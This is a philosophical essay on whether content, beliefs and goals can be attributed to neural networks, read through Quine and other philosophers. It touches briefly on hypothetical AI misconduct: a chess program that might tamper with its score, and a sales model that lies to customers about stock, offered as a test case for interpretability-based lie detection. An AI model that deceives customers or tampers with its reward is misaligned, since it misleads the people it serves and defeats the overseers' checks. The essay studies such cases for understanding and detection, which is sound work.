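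Existing methods can attribute some kinds of content. Chalmers describes experiments by Feng and colleagues in which probes first find a name and a country in a model's activations, and another probe detects whether the model has linked them. Together the probes yield a proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended but mostly produce concepts rather than whole propositions. Models that write out their reasoning produce whole propositions, but these are often false accounts of why the model gave its answer. Hardly any of these methods deal with goals.

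An obvious objection is that too many logs will fit the same model. Suppose one log records that the chess program wants to win, and thinks its queen move has a 0.8 chance of winning and its rook move 0.5. Another log could record that the program wants to lose, and thinks the queen move has a 0.8 chance of losing and the rook move 0.5. If there are no draws, both logs predict the queen move.

Lewis's principle of Charity excludes the rival log if the position on the board favours the queen move. Internal evidence can exclude it too, for example if the program evaluates positions accurately and picks the best one for its own side. Other rivals are harder to exclude. Chalmers says that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies, while theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. He expects a good theory to use both.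 He also allows for contents that depend on the environment, and suggests that a log could often use "the clear liquid around here" when we don't know whether "water" is justified.

Some of the remaining choice between logs is harmless. If a proxy function reinterprets every entry in a log, the log still predicts the same moves, so a person monitoring the program loses nothing by ignoring the change. The objection is serious when the remaining logs would require different precautions. "Win the game" and "get the scoring program to record a win" fit the same play while the program cannot tamper with the score. Once it can, the two logs predict different behaviour, so a researcher can test them.

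In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have beliefs and desires that a log could record. They go through the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each. The models' states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, share some of the structure of what they represent, and result from selection during training. The models' behaviour also suggests that they can reason about the world in familiar ways. Because Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose between the theories, their conclusion would still hold if most of the theories turned out to be false.

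Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief and desire. Nearly every theory of those states also requires dispositions to act, and a language model mostly writes. The question is then whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Such behaviour is also the right kind of evidence for Dennett's account. If a model's apparent goal changes whenever someone rewords the prompt, describing its behaviour in terms of that goal requires so many exceptions that the description is hardly simpler than one that leaves the goal out.

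### A table with every answer in it

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation using only an enormous look-up table, which stores a reply for every way the conversation might have gone so far. Most people feel that such a machine would believe nothing, although it could behave the same way as a thoughtful person.

Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the objection requires only that such a system be possible in principle, because it concerns what makes an attribution of belief true.

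The table causes the most trouble for accounts that rely on behaviour alone. Davidson's interpreter would find it rational and mostly right, and its replies would show a real pattern by Dennett's test. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws a related distinction for language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. They have beliefs if having beliefs is only a matter of dispositions, but may lack them if beliefs require an internal organisation like ours. Someone who holds the dispositional view could accept that the table has beliefs and blame our reluctance on how hard the table is to imagine.

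Lewis can give a better reply, because his physical facts include which internal states cause which others. A person's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris helps to cause many different remarks and actions. In the table, a separate entry produces each reply, and no single state helps to cause all the replies about the tower. Egan could say that the table computes its replies differently from a person, so nothing in it is similar enough for the gloss that suits a person to apply. For Cappelen and Dever, much would depend on how the table came to exist. If people had written the entries, its replies might be about Paris the way sentences in a guidebook are.

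A researcher can check how far a network resembles the table by altering part of it and seeing which replies change. Changing one entry in the table changes only one reply. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change had affected something that contributes to many answers. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower. In this respect the model falls somewhere between a person and the table, and we can't describe that difference if we ignore the inside of the network.

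### Whether such content can cause anything

If content depends on an interpreter, it seems unable to cause anything. A network's next output depends on its activations and weights, not on what anyone says they mean. Yet people say that a model answered "Paris" because it represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris.

Dennett argues that this relies on too narrow an idea of causes. A sign in a restaurant window that says "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning affects the size of the crowd more than changing its typeface does. He thinks that if varying the meaning reliably varies the result, meaning is a cause in the ordinary scientific sense, even though the physical process in each case involves only light and nerves. The patterns he describes also exist whether or not anyone finds them.

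On the measurement view, content describes a state the way a number describes a temperature. The number 20 doesn't melt ice, but the state we describe with it does, and the description tells us which other states would do the same. Egan accepts that content has no causal role and attributes the effects to the vehicles, the physical states that carry the content. A critic might say that this leaves mistakes unexplained, as when tiny changes to a picture make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. On her account, the activations explain why the network produces the label, and the content we attribute to them explains only why we call the label wrong.

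Realism about content doesn't avoid the problem. Where a coin was minted determines whether it is genuine, but a vending machine responds only to its size and weight, so a perfect forgery works just as well. Similarly, if the content of SmartCredit's score depends on the network's history, a duplicate with a different history could produce a score with different content, but it would still be 550 for Lucie. History can explain how the network came to have its weights, but once it has them, the content has no further effect on the output. Describing states by their content helps explain what the network does if it lets us predict what would happen if those states were different, and all these accounts can allow that it does.

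### Detecting a lie

A lie is an assertion that the speaker takes to be false. Lie detection for language models therefore seems to depend on what the model takes to be true, and it may seem that only a proposition stored inside the model could determine that.

Lewis's account allows for lies without appealing to inner meanings, since his principle of Manifestation has an exception for people with a reason to deceive. Suppose a model that sells kettles tells customers that a kettle is in stock, but orders more from the supplier and refuses to schedule any deliveries. The interpretation that makes most sense of this behavior is that the model takes the kettle to be out of stock and wants the sale. It would be further evidence if the model's activations resembled those that occur when it tells the manager that there are none left.

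A state inside a model can represent something without being a belief, so finding information there isn't enough to show that the model believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) attributes the difference to the standards of correctness that govern beliefs. For example, a model might represent a kettle as out of stock only because a customer has just said so. A detector needs to find a state that guides what the model does across different tasks, which is close to the use standard for belief-like states.

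A lie detector doesn't need to settle what every word refers to. If we reinterpret "kettle" with a proxy function, we can reinterpret the model's assertion and its belief in the same way, and they will still contradict each other, much as comparisons between temperature differences still hold after a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Dennett's kind of indeterminacy is more of a threat. Two equally good interpretations of the model might differ on whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, and a detector's output of "lie" would then reflect its designers' choice of interpretation.

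It also matters whether the model's states are about kettles or only about what people tend to write. If it wrote "in stock" because those words usually come next in a sales conversation, without representing that claim about the kettle as false, it wasn't lying. A researcher could change the stock records without changing the conversation, then do the reverse, and see which change affects the orders to the supplier.

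## A Quinean description of a network, worked through

Someone can interpret a model as lying, or as believing that a kettle is out of stock, without supposing that it contains meanings. Most philosophers who defend such interpretations still take them to describe the model. Quine's standards suggest starting instead with a description of the network that doesn't mention content. We can then ask how much of what researchers say about content this description can replace.

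### What a strict description includes

Quine imagined restating all of science in the clearest and simplest form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought the variables of the restated theory would range only over physical objects and sets. The chips that run a network are physical objects. Activations are lists of numbers and directions are lines, and mathematicians can construct both from sets, so a strict description of the network may include them.

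Directions also meet Quine's demand for a clear standard of identity. Two lists of numbers (other than lists of zeros) give the same direction if and only if one is a multiple of the other. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) give the same direction, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) give different directions, although their cosine similarity is 0.96. Latents are just as easy to count, because each has a number in its dictionary. But whether a latent for "coffee" and a latent for "references to coffee" have the same meaning depends on whether the labels are synonymous, and Quine found no adequate standard for synonymy.

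On this view, every direction in activation space exists, including the bridge direction, so the discovery was that the model's later layers respond distinctively to changes along that one. A theory that has to mention directions to describe such facts is committed to their existence. When two dictionaries contain different directions, both sets exist, and the open question is which of them the network uses.

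Activations also meet Quine's requirement that physical facts determine any facts about a subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example that the energy of a body's molecules determines its temperature. The state of the chips determines a network's activations in much the same way, but Quine would expect no physical fact to determine what an activation refers to.

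The number of directions stays the same whatever the words for them refer to. Proxy functions apply to directions too, since Quine thought reference was indeterminate even for words about numbers. But a proxy function is one to one, so it always replaces two directions with two proxies.

A strict description also has to cover interventions, and Quine distrusted sentences about what would happen if things were different. In an example he adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whether Caesar would use the atom bomb or catapults if he were in command depends on which facts about Caesar and the modern world the speaker holds fixed.

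Quine was more relaxed about dispositions that depend on an object's structure. To call a dry sugar lump soluble is roughly to claim that it has the same structure as something that dissolves:

∃y (M(x, y) ∧ Dissolves(y))

Here M(x, y) means that x and y are alike in molecular structure. This approach suits networks even better, because the relevant structure is the weights, which researchers know exactly. Let g be the function that the later layers compute. The conditional "If the activation were h + 5w, the model would write 'are'" then becomes g(h + 5w) = "are", which anyone can check by arithmetic. The researcher specifies the change to the activation and keeps everything else fixed.

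### Labels as translations

In *Word and Object*, Quine applies this approach to belief. "He believes there is a rabbit there" becomes, roughly, "If someone asked him, he would assent to a sentence that has the stimulus meaning for him that 'There's a rabbit' has for us." The same stimulations would prompt him to assent to his sentence and us to assent to ours. A dog has no sentences, but Quine thinks we can make sense of "The dog believes there is a rabbit there" if the dog is disposed to tell rabbits from other things.

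A latent is more like the dog than the man. It can't assent to anything, but it is active on some inputs and not on others. A researcher can compare those inputs with the ones that would prompt an English speaker to assent to a sentence. For a latent L, a sentence S and a fixed set of test inputs:

T(L) = the inputs on which L is active above a chosen level

A(S) = the inputs that would prompt the speaker to assent to S

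match = |T(L) ∩ A(S)| / |T(L) ∪ A(S)|

The match is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researcher can also raise L and check whether the model's new output prompts assent to S. The label is a sentence of her own language, offered as a translation because it does well on both tests.

This won't have quite the same meaning as "L means the bridge". The logician Alonzo Church raised a similar objection to "Tom believes-true in English 'Cicero denounced Catiline'" as a paraphrase of an ordinary belief report. He argued that the two must differ in meaning, because a German who knew no English would learn less from a translation of the paraphrase than from a translation of the original. Quine replied that he was no longer aiming for sameness of meaning, only for a sentence that would serve whatever purposes of the original were worth serving.

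Quine objected to the word "English" in the paraphrase because it is unclear when two languages are the same. He preferred to mention a speaker, which makes belief a relation between a believer, a sentence and a person who uses that sentence in a certain way. A latent's label is also relative to a speaker, which for most latents is the language model that wrote the label.

### "This latent means the Golden Gate Bridge"

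A first paraphrase is "L is active on roughly the inputs that prompt assent to 'That's the Golden Gate Bridge', and raising L makes the model write about that bridge." Suppose the researcher tests L on 100 photographs, of which 20 show the Golden Gate Bridge and 20 show other big suspension bridges. L is active on 22 photographs: 18 of the Golden Gate Bridge, two of other suspension bridges, and two of Alcatraz.

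| Sentence | Photographs that prompt assent | Shared with L | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| That's the Golden Gate Bridge | 20 | 18 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| That's a big suspension bridge | 40 | 20 | 20/42 = 0.48 |
| Those are undetached parts of the Golden Gate Bridge | 20 | 18 | 18/24 = 0.75 |

A researcher can do nearly everything with the paraphrase that she does with the label. She can predict which photographs will activate L and what will happen if she increases its activation, and she has a reason to prefer the first sentence to the second. She can also describe a latent that is active on pictures of the bridge but makes the model write about fog, where the word "means" would force her to choose between the two.

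She loses the claim that L is about the bridge *rather than* its parts. The same photographs prompt assent to the first and third sentences, and any text the model writes about the bridge is also about something with those parts. She would normally choose the first sentence because it is shorter and more natural. She also loses a sharp boundary, since the match depends on the activation threshold she sets for L and on which photographs she includes.

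### "The two models share the concept of negation"

Negation is different because no photograph can show it. A latent that is active on the word "not" might be responding only to the spelling, so most of the evidence has to come from the effects of changing the activations. If researchers can read from each model's activations the probability it assigns to a statement, then a change that works like adding "not" should turn a probability of p into about 1 − p.

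If model A gives "The soup is hot" a probability of 0.2, the change should raise it to about 0.8, and making the change twice should bring it back to 0.2. A change that turned "hot" into its opposite, "cold", might produce only 0.3, because the soup is probably lukewarm. We can then paraphrase the shared-concept claim as "Model A has a change of this kind, and so does model B." This paraphrase mentions two changes and a test that both pass, but no third thing that the models share.

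The Quinean description loses less here than with the bridge. Quine thought that a linguist could identify "not" from patterns of assent and dissent, and a proxy function doesn't change those patterns. Someone who believes in concepts might still want to distinguish the concept of negation from that of falsehood. This test can't do that, because "It is not raining" and "It is false that it is raining" require the same change in probability. Sharing also becomes a matter of degree, since Model B might pass the test on short statements but fail on sentences with three negatives.

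General claims about shared concepts are harder to replace. Quine was ready to give up sentences such as "Paul believes something that Elmer does not", which he found trivial except as an introduction to more specific information. But "The new model has a concept that the old one lacks" could be an important warning. A strict version is "Some latent of the new model matches no latent of the old one above 0.5." This is still useful, although whether it is true depends on the threshold and the dictionaries. "The models share exactly 4,000 concepts" has no good replacement, because different dictionaries would give different totals.

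### "The model misrepresented the square as empty"

This statement might explain why a network trained on the board game Othello predicted a move onto an occupied square. Its paraphrase has three parts:

- The activation was of a kind that normally occurs when the square is empty.
- The later layers responded to it as they normally respond to activations of that kind.
- There was a disc on the square.

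A researcher can check each part. The paraphrase still explains the illegal move, because it predicts that changing the activation to the kind that normally occurs with a disc would prevent the mistake.

The strict description records what was on the square when the activation occurred, but it doesn't classify any case as a mistake. Suppose activations of this kind occurred in 10,000 test positions. The square was empty in 9,990 of them, and in the other ten it held a disc that had changed colour at least five times. We could take the activation to mean "empty" and count ten errors, or take it to mean "empty or flipped at least five times" and count none.

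Quine's account of how we report other people's thoughts suggests where the idea of a mistake comes from. He thinks we report a belief by imagining ourselves in the believer's state and saying what would come naturally to us. A researcher who does this for the network says "That square is empty", which is false. We can call this the network's error as long as we remember that the false sentence is the researcher's, in English.

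### The double standard

Quine doesn't think people should talk only in such paraphrases. In "The Double Standard", a section of *Word and Object*, he compares quoting a person's exact words with reporting a bird call. Both record a physical event and let the listener draw conclusions. But to report *that* someone said something, we have to put ourselves in her place, which Quine calls an "essentially dramatic act".

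We can judge such reports as more or less faithful, but Quine sees no strict measure of faithfulness. How far a report may depart from the original words depends on why we are making it, so the same report can be true on one occasion and false on another. Similarly, "references to coffee" is a good enough label for the latent that also responds to "coffin" if someone is only using the latent to make the model recommend coffee, but a bad one if she is using it to count mentions of coffee in obituaries.

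Quine then turns to a thesis he traces to the philosopher Franz Brentano, that words like "believes" and "means" can't be explained without using other words of the same family. Someone who accepts this could conclude that the study of the mind needs its own vocabulary or, as Quine does, that this vocabulary has no place in science. He thinks taking the vocabulary at face value means assuming there is always a correct translation, and he had argued that people's dispositions to speak don't determine one.

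Quine therefore recommends two ways of speaking. When we are "limning the true and ultimate structure of reality", and usually when we are stating the fundamental laws of a science, we should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. For other purposes, we may keep talking about beliefs, which he agrees is indispensable in practice. His strict description leaves out even the belief reports that he can paraphrase, because we can do without any sentence that we can paraphrase.

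Quine accepted numbers because physics can't do without them, but he would say that contents aren't indispensable in the same way. Physicists need numbers to state their theory at all, whereas a complete description of a network's calculations doesn't need contents. Rejecting contents can still look inconsistent, because people need them when they don't have time to follow billions of multiplications. Dennett's test for real patterns gives a good reason to accept the regularities that researchers describe with content words, but it doesn't show that those regularities have only one correct wording.

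### The case for eliminating beliefs

Quine wanted to keep talk of belief for everyday use. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They don't argue that human memory does work like this.

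A theory can be wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about how the planets move. To decide whether the things in an old theory exist, Ramsey and colleagues ask whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to them. They think common sense takes each belief to be a separate state that has content and can cause behaviour or other beliefs without the rest.

In one example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, and Clouseau infers that he is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he inferred this from the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both. On the same view, a man can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else.

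Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seems to have no such separate states. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the rest. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

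Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same 16 propositions as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Each weight helps to store many propositions, so they think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition about dogs' fur caused a particular answer. They also argue that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature that a scientific law could mention, apart from storing it.

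One objection is that each proposition produces its own pattern in the hidden units, so the patterns could be the beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a person can keep a belief for years, whereas a network has a pattern only while it is processing the relevant input. Another suggestion is that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

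They concede, however, that a hidden way of storing propositions separately would seriously undermine their argument. Later research has found something similar, but not the same. Sparse autoencoders find separate directions, but these mostly correspond to subjects, not whole propositions. The edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome suggests that such a model's storage is less thoroughly mixed than Network A's, but the edit didn't carry over to every related answer, which a change of belief should do.

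In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan questions the inference that a system without a separate state for each belief has no beliefs. She points out that the absence of tables and chairs from quantum physics doesn't show that there aren't any. If beliefs are patterns in what a system does, Network A can believe that dogs have fur without a separate part for that belief.

Quine's argument doesn't depend on how a network stores information. If researchers found one neuron for each proposition, Ramsey and colleagues would have to withdraw their conclusion about that network. Quine would still ask what makes a given neuron stand for "Dogs have fur" and not for a reinterpretation of it. The third paraphrase above, however, is easier to apply if networks have separate states. Ramsey and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who warned that when a network fails,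 it may be impossible to trace the failure to any particular state. In such a network, there would be no single activation to describe as misrepresenting the square.

### Gavagai and machine learning

Two recent papers apply Quine's rabbit example to machine learning. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses an image classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" when they showed snow, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Demichelis argues that the classifier faces the inscrutability of reference, as Quine's linguist does, and that researchers can hope only for partial interpretations of such systems.

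The comparison fits the classifier's training pictures but not the researchers' position. If wolves and snow always appear together in training, the pictures don't show which of them the label is for. But anyone can test the classifier on a picture of a wolf in a meadow. Researchers found the problem with a method that measures how much each part of a picture contributes to the answer. No picture could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, so the wolf example is only a case of underdetermination.

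Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use "gavagai" to argue that fluent conversation doesn't show that a person and a machine understand each other. They propose that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure, and that AI systems should acquire human concepts before anyone tries to give them human values. They compare the problem to a child and an adult sharing out juice. The child thinks a tall glass holds more than a short one, even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both, so the child and the adult will struggle to agree on what is fair.

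Shared structure would not answer Quine's argument, since a proxy function can reinterpret two systems together and leave their structure the same. But Rane and colleagues are mainly worried about practical failures, such as a self-driving car that doesn't recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. To prevent such failures, it is enough for the car's states to have roughly the same triggers and effects as a human driver's. Their stated goal is communication that works as well as communication between people, which is close to the standard Quine set late in his career for a translation manual.

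In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) finds relativity in a different place, the question of whether a language model's outputs track things as language does. Building on work by the philosopher Huw Price, Leighton distinguishes representing something by using words in the right inferences from representing it by keeping track of it. A fuel gauge represents in the second way, and so does language that people use to track things. Leighton thinks language models clearly have the first kind of competence. Whether their outputs also have the linguistic kind of tracking content depends on the framework, which may require only that people take up the outputs as language, or may also require intentions, causal links or functions.

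Quine thinks what a sentence is about is relative to a translation manual, while Leighton makes the further claim that whether a model's sentence has this kind of content at all is relative to a theory of what such content requires. Two people could translate a model's output the same way and still disagree about whether it has such content. Leighton also distinguishes being sensitive to the norms of language, as models are, from being answerable for what one says, which Leighton thinks models are not. This distinction matters for interpreting a model's errors.

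### Whether errors need a norm

According to a common objection, dispositions can't explain error because they include the errors. A faulty calculator is disposed to answer "5" to some sums that equal 4. A complete list of its dispositions includes those answers without marking them as mistakes. The same is true of the network's responses to the ten unusual positions in the Othello example. To count those responses as errors, we seem to need a fact about how the network *ought* to respond.

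Shea's account partly answers this by taking the standard from the network's history. Training worked against predictions of illegal moves, and we can state this without mentioning meanings. But training didn't directly correct any internal state, and Shea's way of extending the standard to internal states doesn't decide between several possible contents.

A Quinean could also accept that there is an "ought" and deny that it is a further fact about the network. The philosopher Paul Boghossian notes that norms seem to make content harder to explain in natural terms but might also offer a way out. If attributing content is making a normative judgement, and normative judgements don't state facts, then attributions of content don't either. On this view, "The model misrepresented the square" describes the three things in the paraphrase and adds that, by our standards, this was a failure. This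 seems adequate for networks, which people build and train for their own purposes. It is harder to accept for a frog, which can snap at the wrong thing when nobody is there to apply a standard.

### Generalising across models

Suppose researchers find that five models use shorter words when they take the user to be a child. Each model uses a different direction, with no numbers in common. If "takes the user to be a child" has no place in serious science, it is unclear how to state this finding. Ramsey and colleagues cited the same problem as a reason to think that common sense and network theory classify things differently.

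Quine explained "soluble" through likeness in structure, which suggests that we can use likeness in triggers and effects here. The generalisation becomes "In any model, raising a state that matches this one in its triggers makes the words shorter." This covers all five models without mentioning contents.

The difficulty comes with the sixth model. To look for the matching state, a researcher has to write new conversations and decide which of them belong among the triggers. A list of the old conversations doesn't settle this, so she asks whether the user seems to be a child. She is then relying on an English sentence and her own judgement in applying it. By Quine's standard, a generalisation that depends on these isn't ready to be a fundamental law.

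If such generalisations keep succeeding with new models, we would have a reason to relax the standard. Quine held that we should look to science, not to some prior philosophy, to learn what there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he used "science" broadly enough to include psychology, economics and history, and people in those fields routinely use words like "believes". But accepting the generalisations would commit us only to states that people can reliably classify with sentences, not to meanings as objects.

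### Knowing what we mean

The philosopher John Searle thought Quine's conclusion about translation was too absurd to accept. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, Searle (2010) starts from the behaviourist assumptions behind Quine's argument. He objects that we know from our own case that we mean rabbits by "rabbit", not undetached rabbit parts. According to Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Searle takes indeterminacy to refute behaviourism about language, because behaviourism leads to a conclusion we know to be false.

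In a reply that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine agrees that his behaviourism implies indeterminacy but denies that this refutes behaviourism. He could accept "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", just as he accepted that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Searle thinks the speaker knows more than that. Hosseinkhani argues that, from within Quine's philosophy, there are problems both with Searle's objection and with a defence of Quine that appeals to our dispositions to speak to explain our authority about our own meanings.

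Whether or not Searle's argument holds for people, it doesn't carry over to networks, because researchers have no first-person knowledge of what a latent means. A language model might write "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", but researchers would have to interpret that output too. If Searle is right, a researcher knows exactly what she means by "the Golden Gate Bridge", but the latent she gives that label might still have no definite meaning. The first and third sentences in the table of photographs would still match the latent equally well.

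### Whether denying content is coherent

Boghossian argues that nobody can coherently deny that there are facts about content. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected papers, gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose someone claims:

(1) All sentences of the form "S has the truth condition p" are false.

A truth condition is what has to be the case for a sentence to be true. It seems that a sentence must have a truth condition to be false. So if (1) is true, the sentences it describes have truth conditions. But (1) also implies that no sentence has a truth condition, which is a contradiction.

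A critic of content could say instead that such sentences are neither true nor false because they don't state facts. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, describes a position of this kind, on which talk about content is still useful but does something other than state facts. Boghossian replies that this position conflicts with a *deflationary* view of truth, on which calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. On that view, every meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition, and "This latent means the Golden Gate Bridge" looks like a meaningful declarative sentence.

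In *Transcendentalism About Content*, Devitt (1990) answers that all arguments of this type beg the question. Someone who rejects the notion of a truth condition won't agree that a sentence needs one to be false. Boghossian assumes that it does when he describes her position, and so credits her with a notion she is trying to give up. Devitt doesn't conclude that there is no content, but he thinks its existence is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by showing that one of the answers is incoherent.

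The first part of Boghossian's argument doesn't apply to Quine, because Quine doesn't claim that labels are false. The second part is more of a problem, since he held something like the deflationary view of truth. If he will assert in conversation that a latent means the bridge, he should also call that sentence true, so he can't use "true" to distinguish strict from everyday description. He can instead distinguish them by claiming that the physical facts fit a label and its rivals equally well. He can claim this without denying that anything has a truth condition, but he still has to show that it holds for networks, one label at a time.
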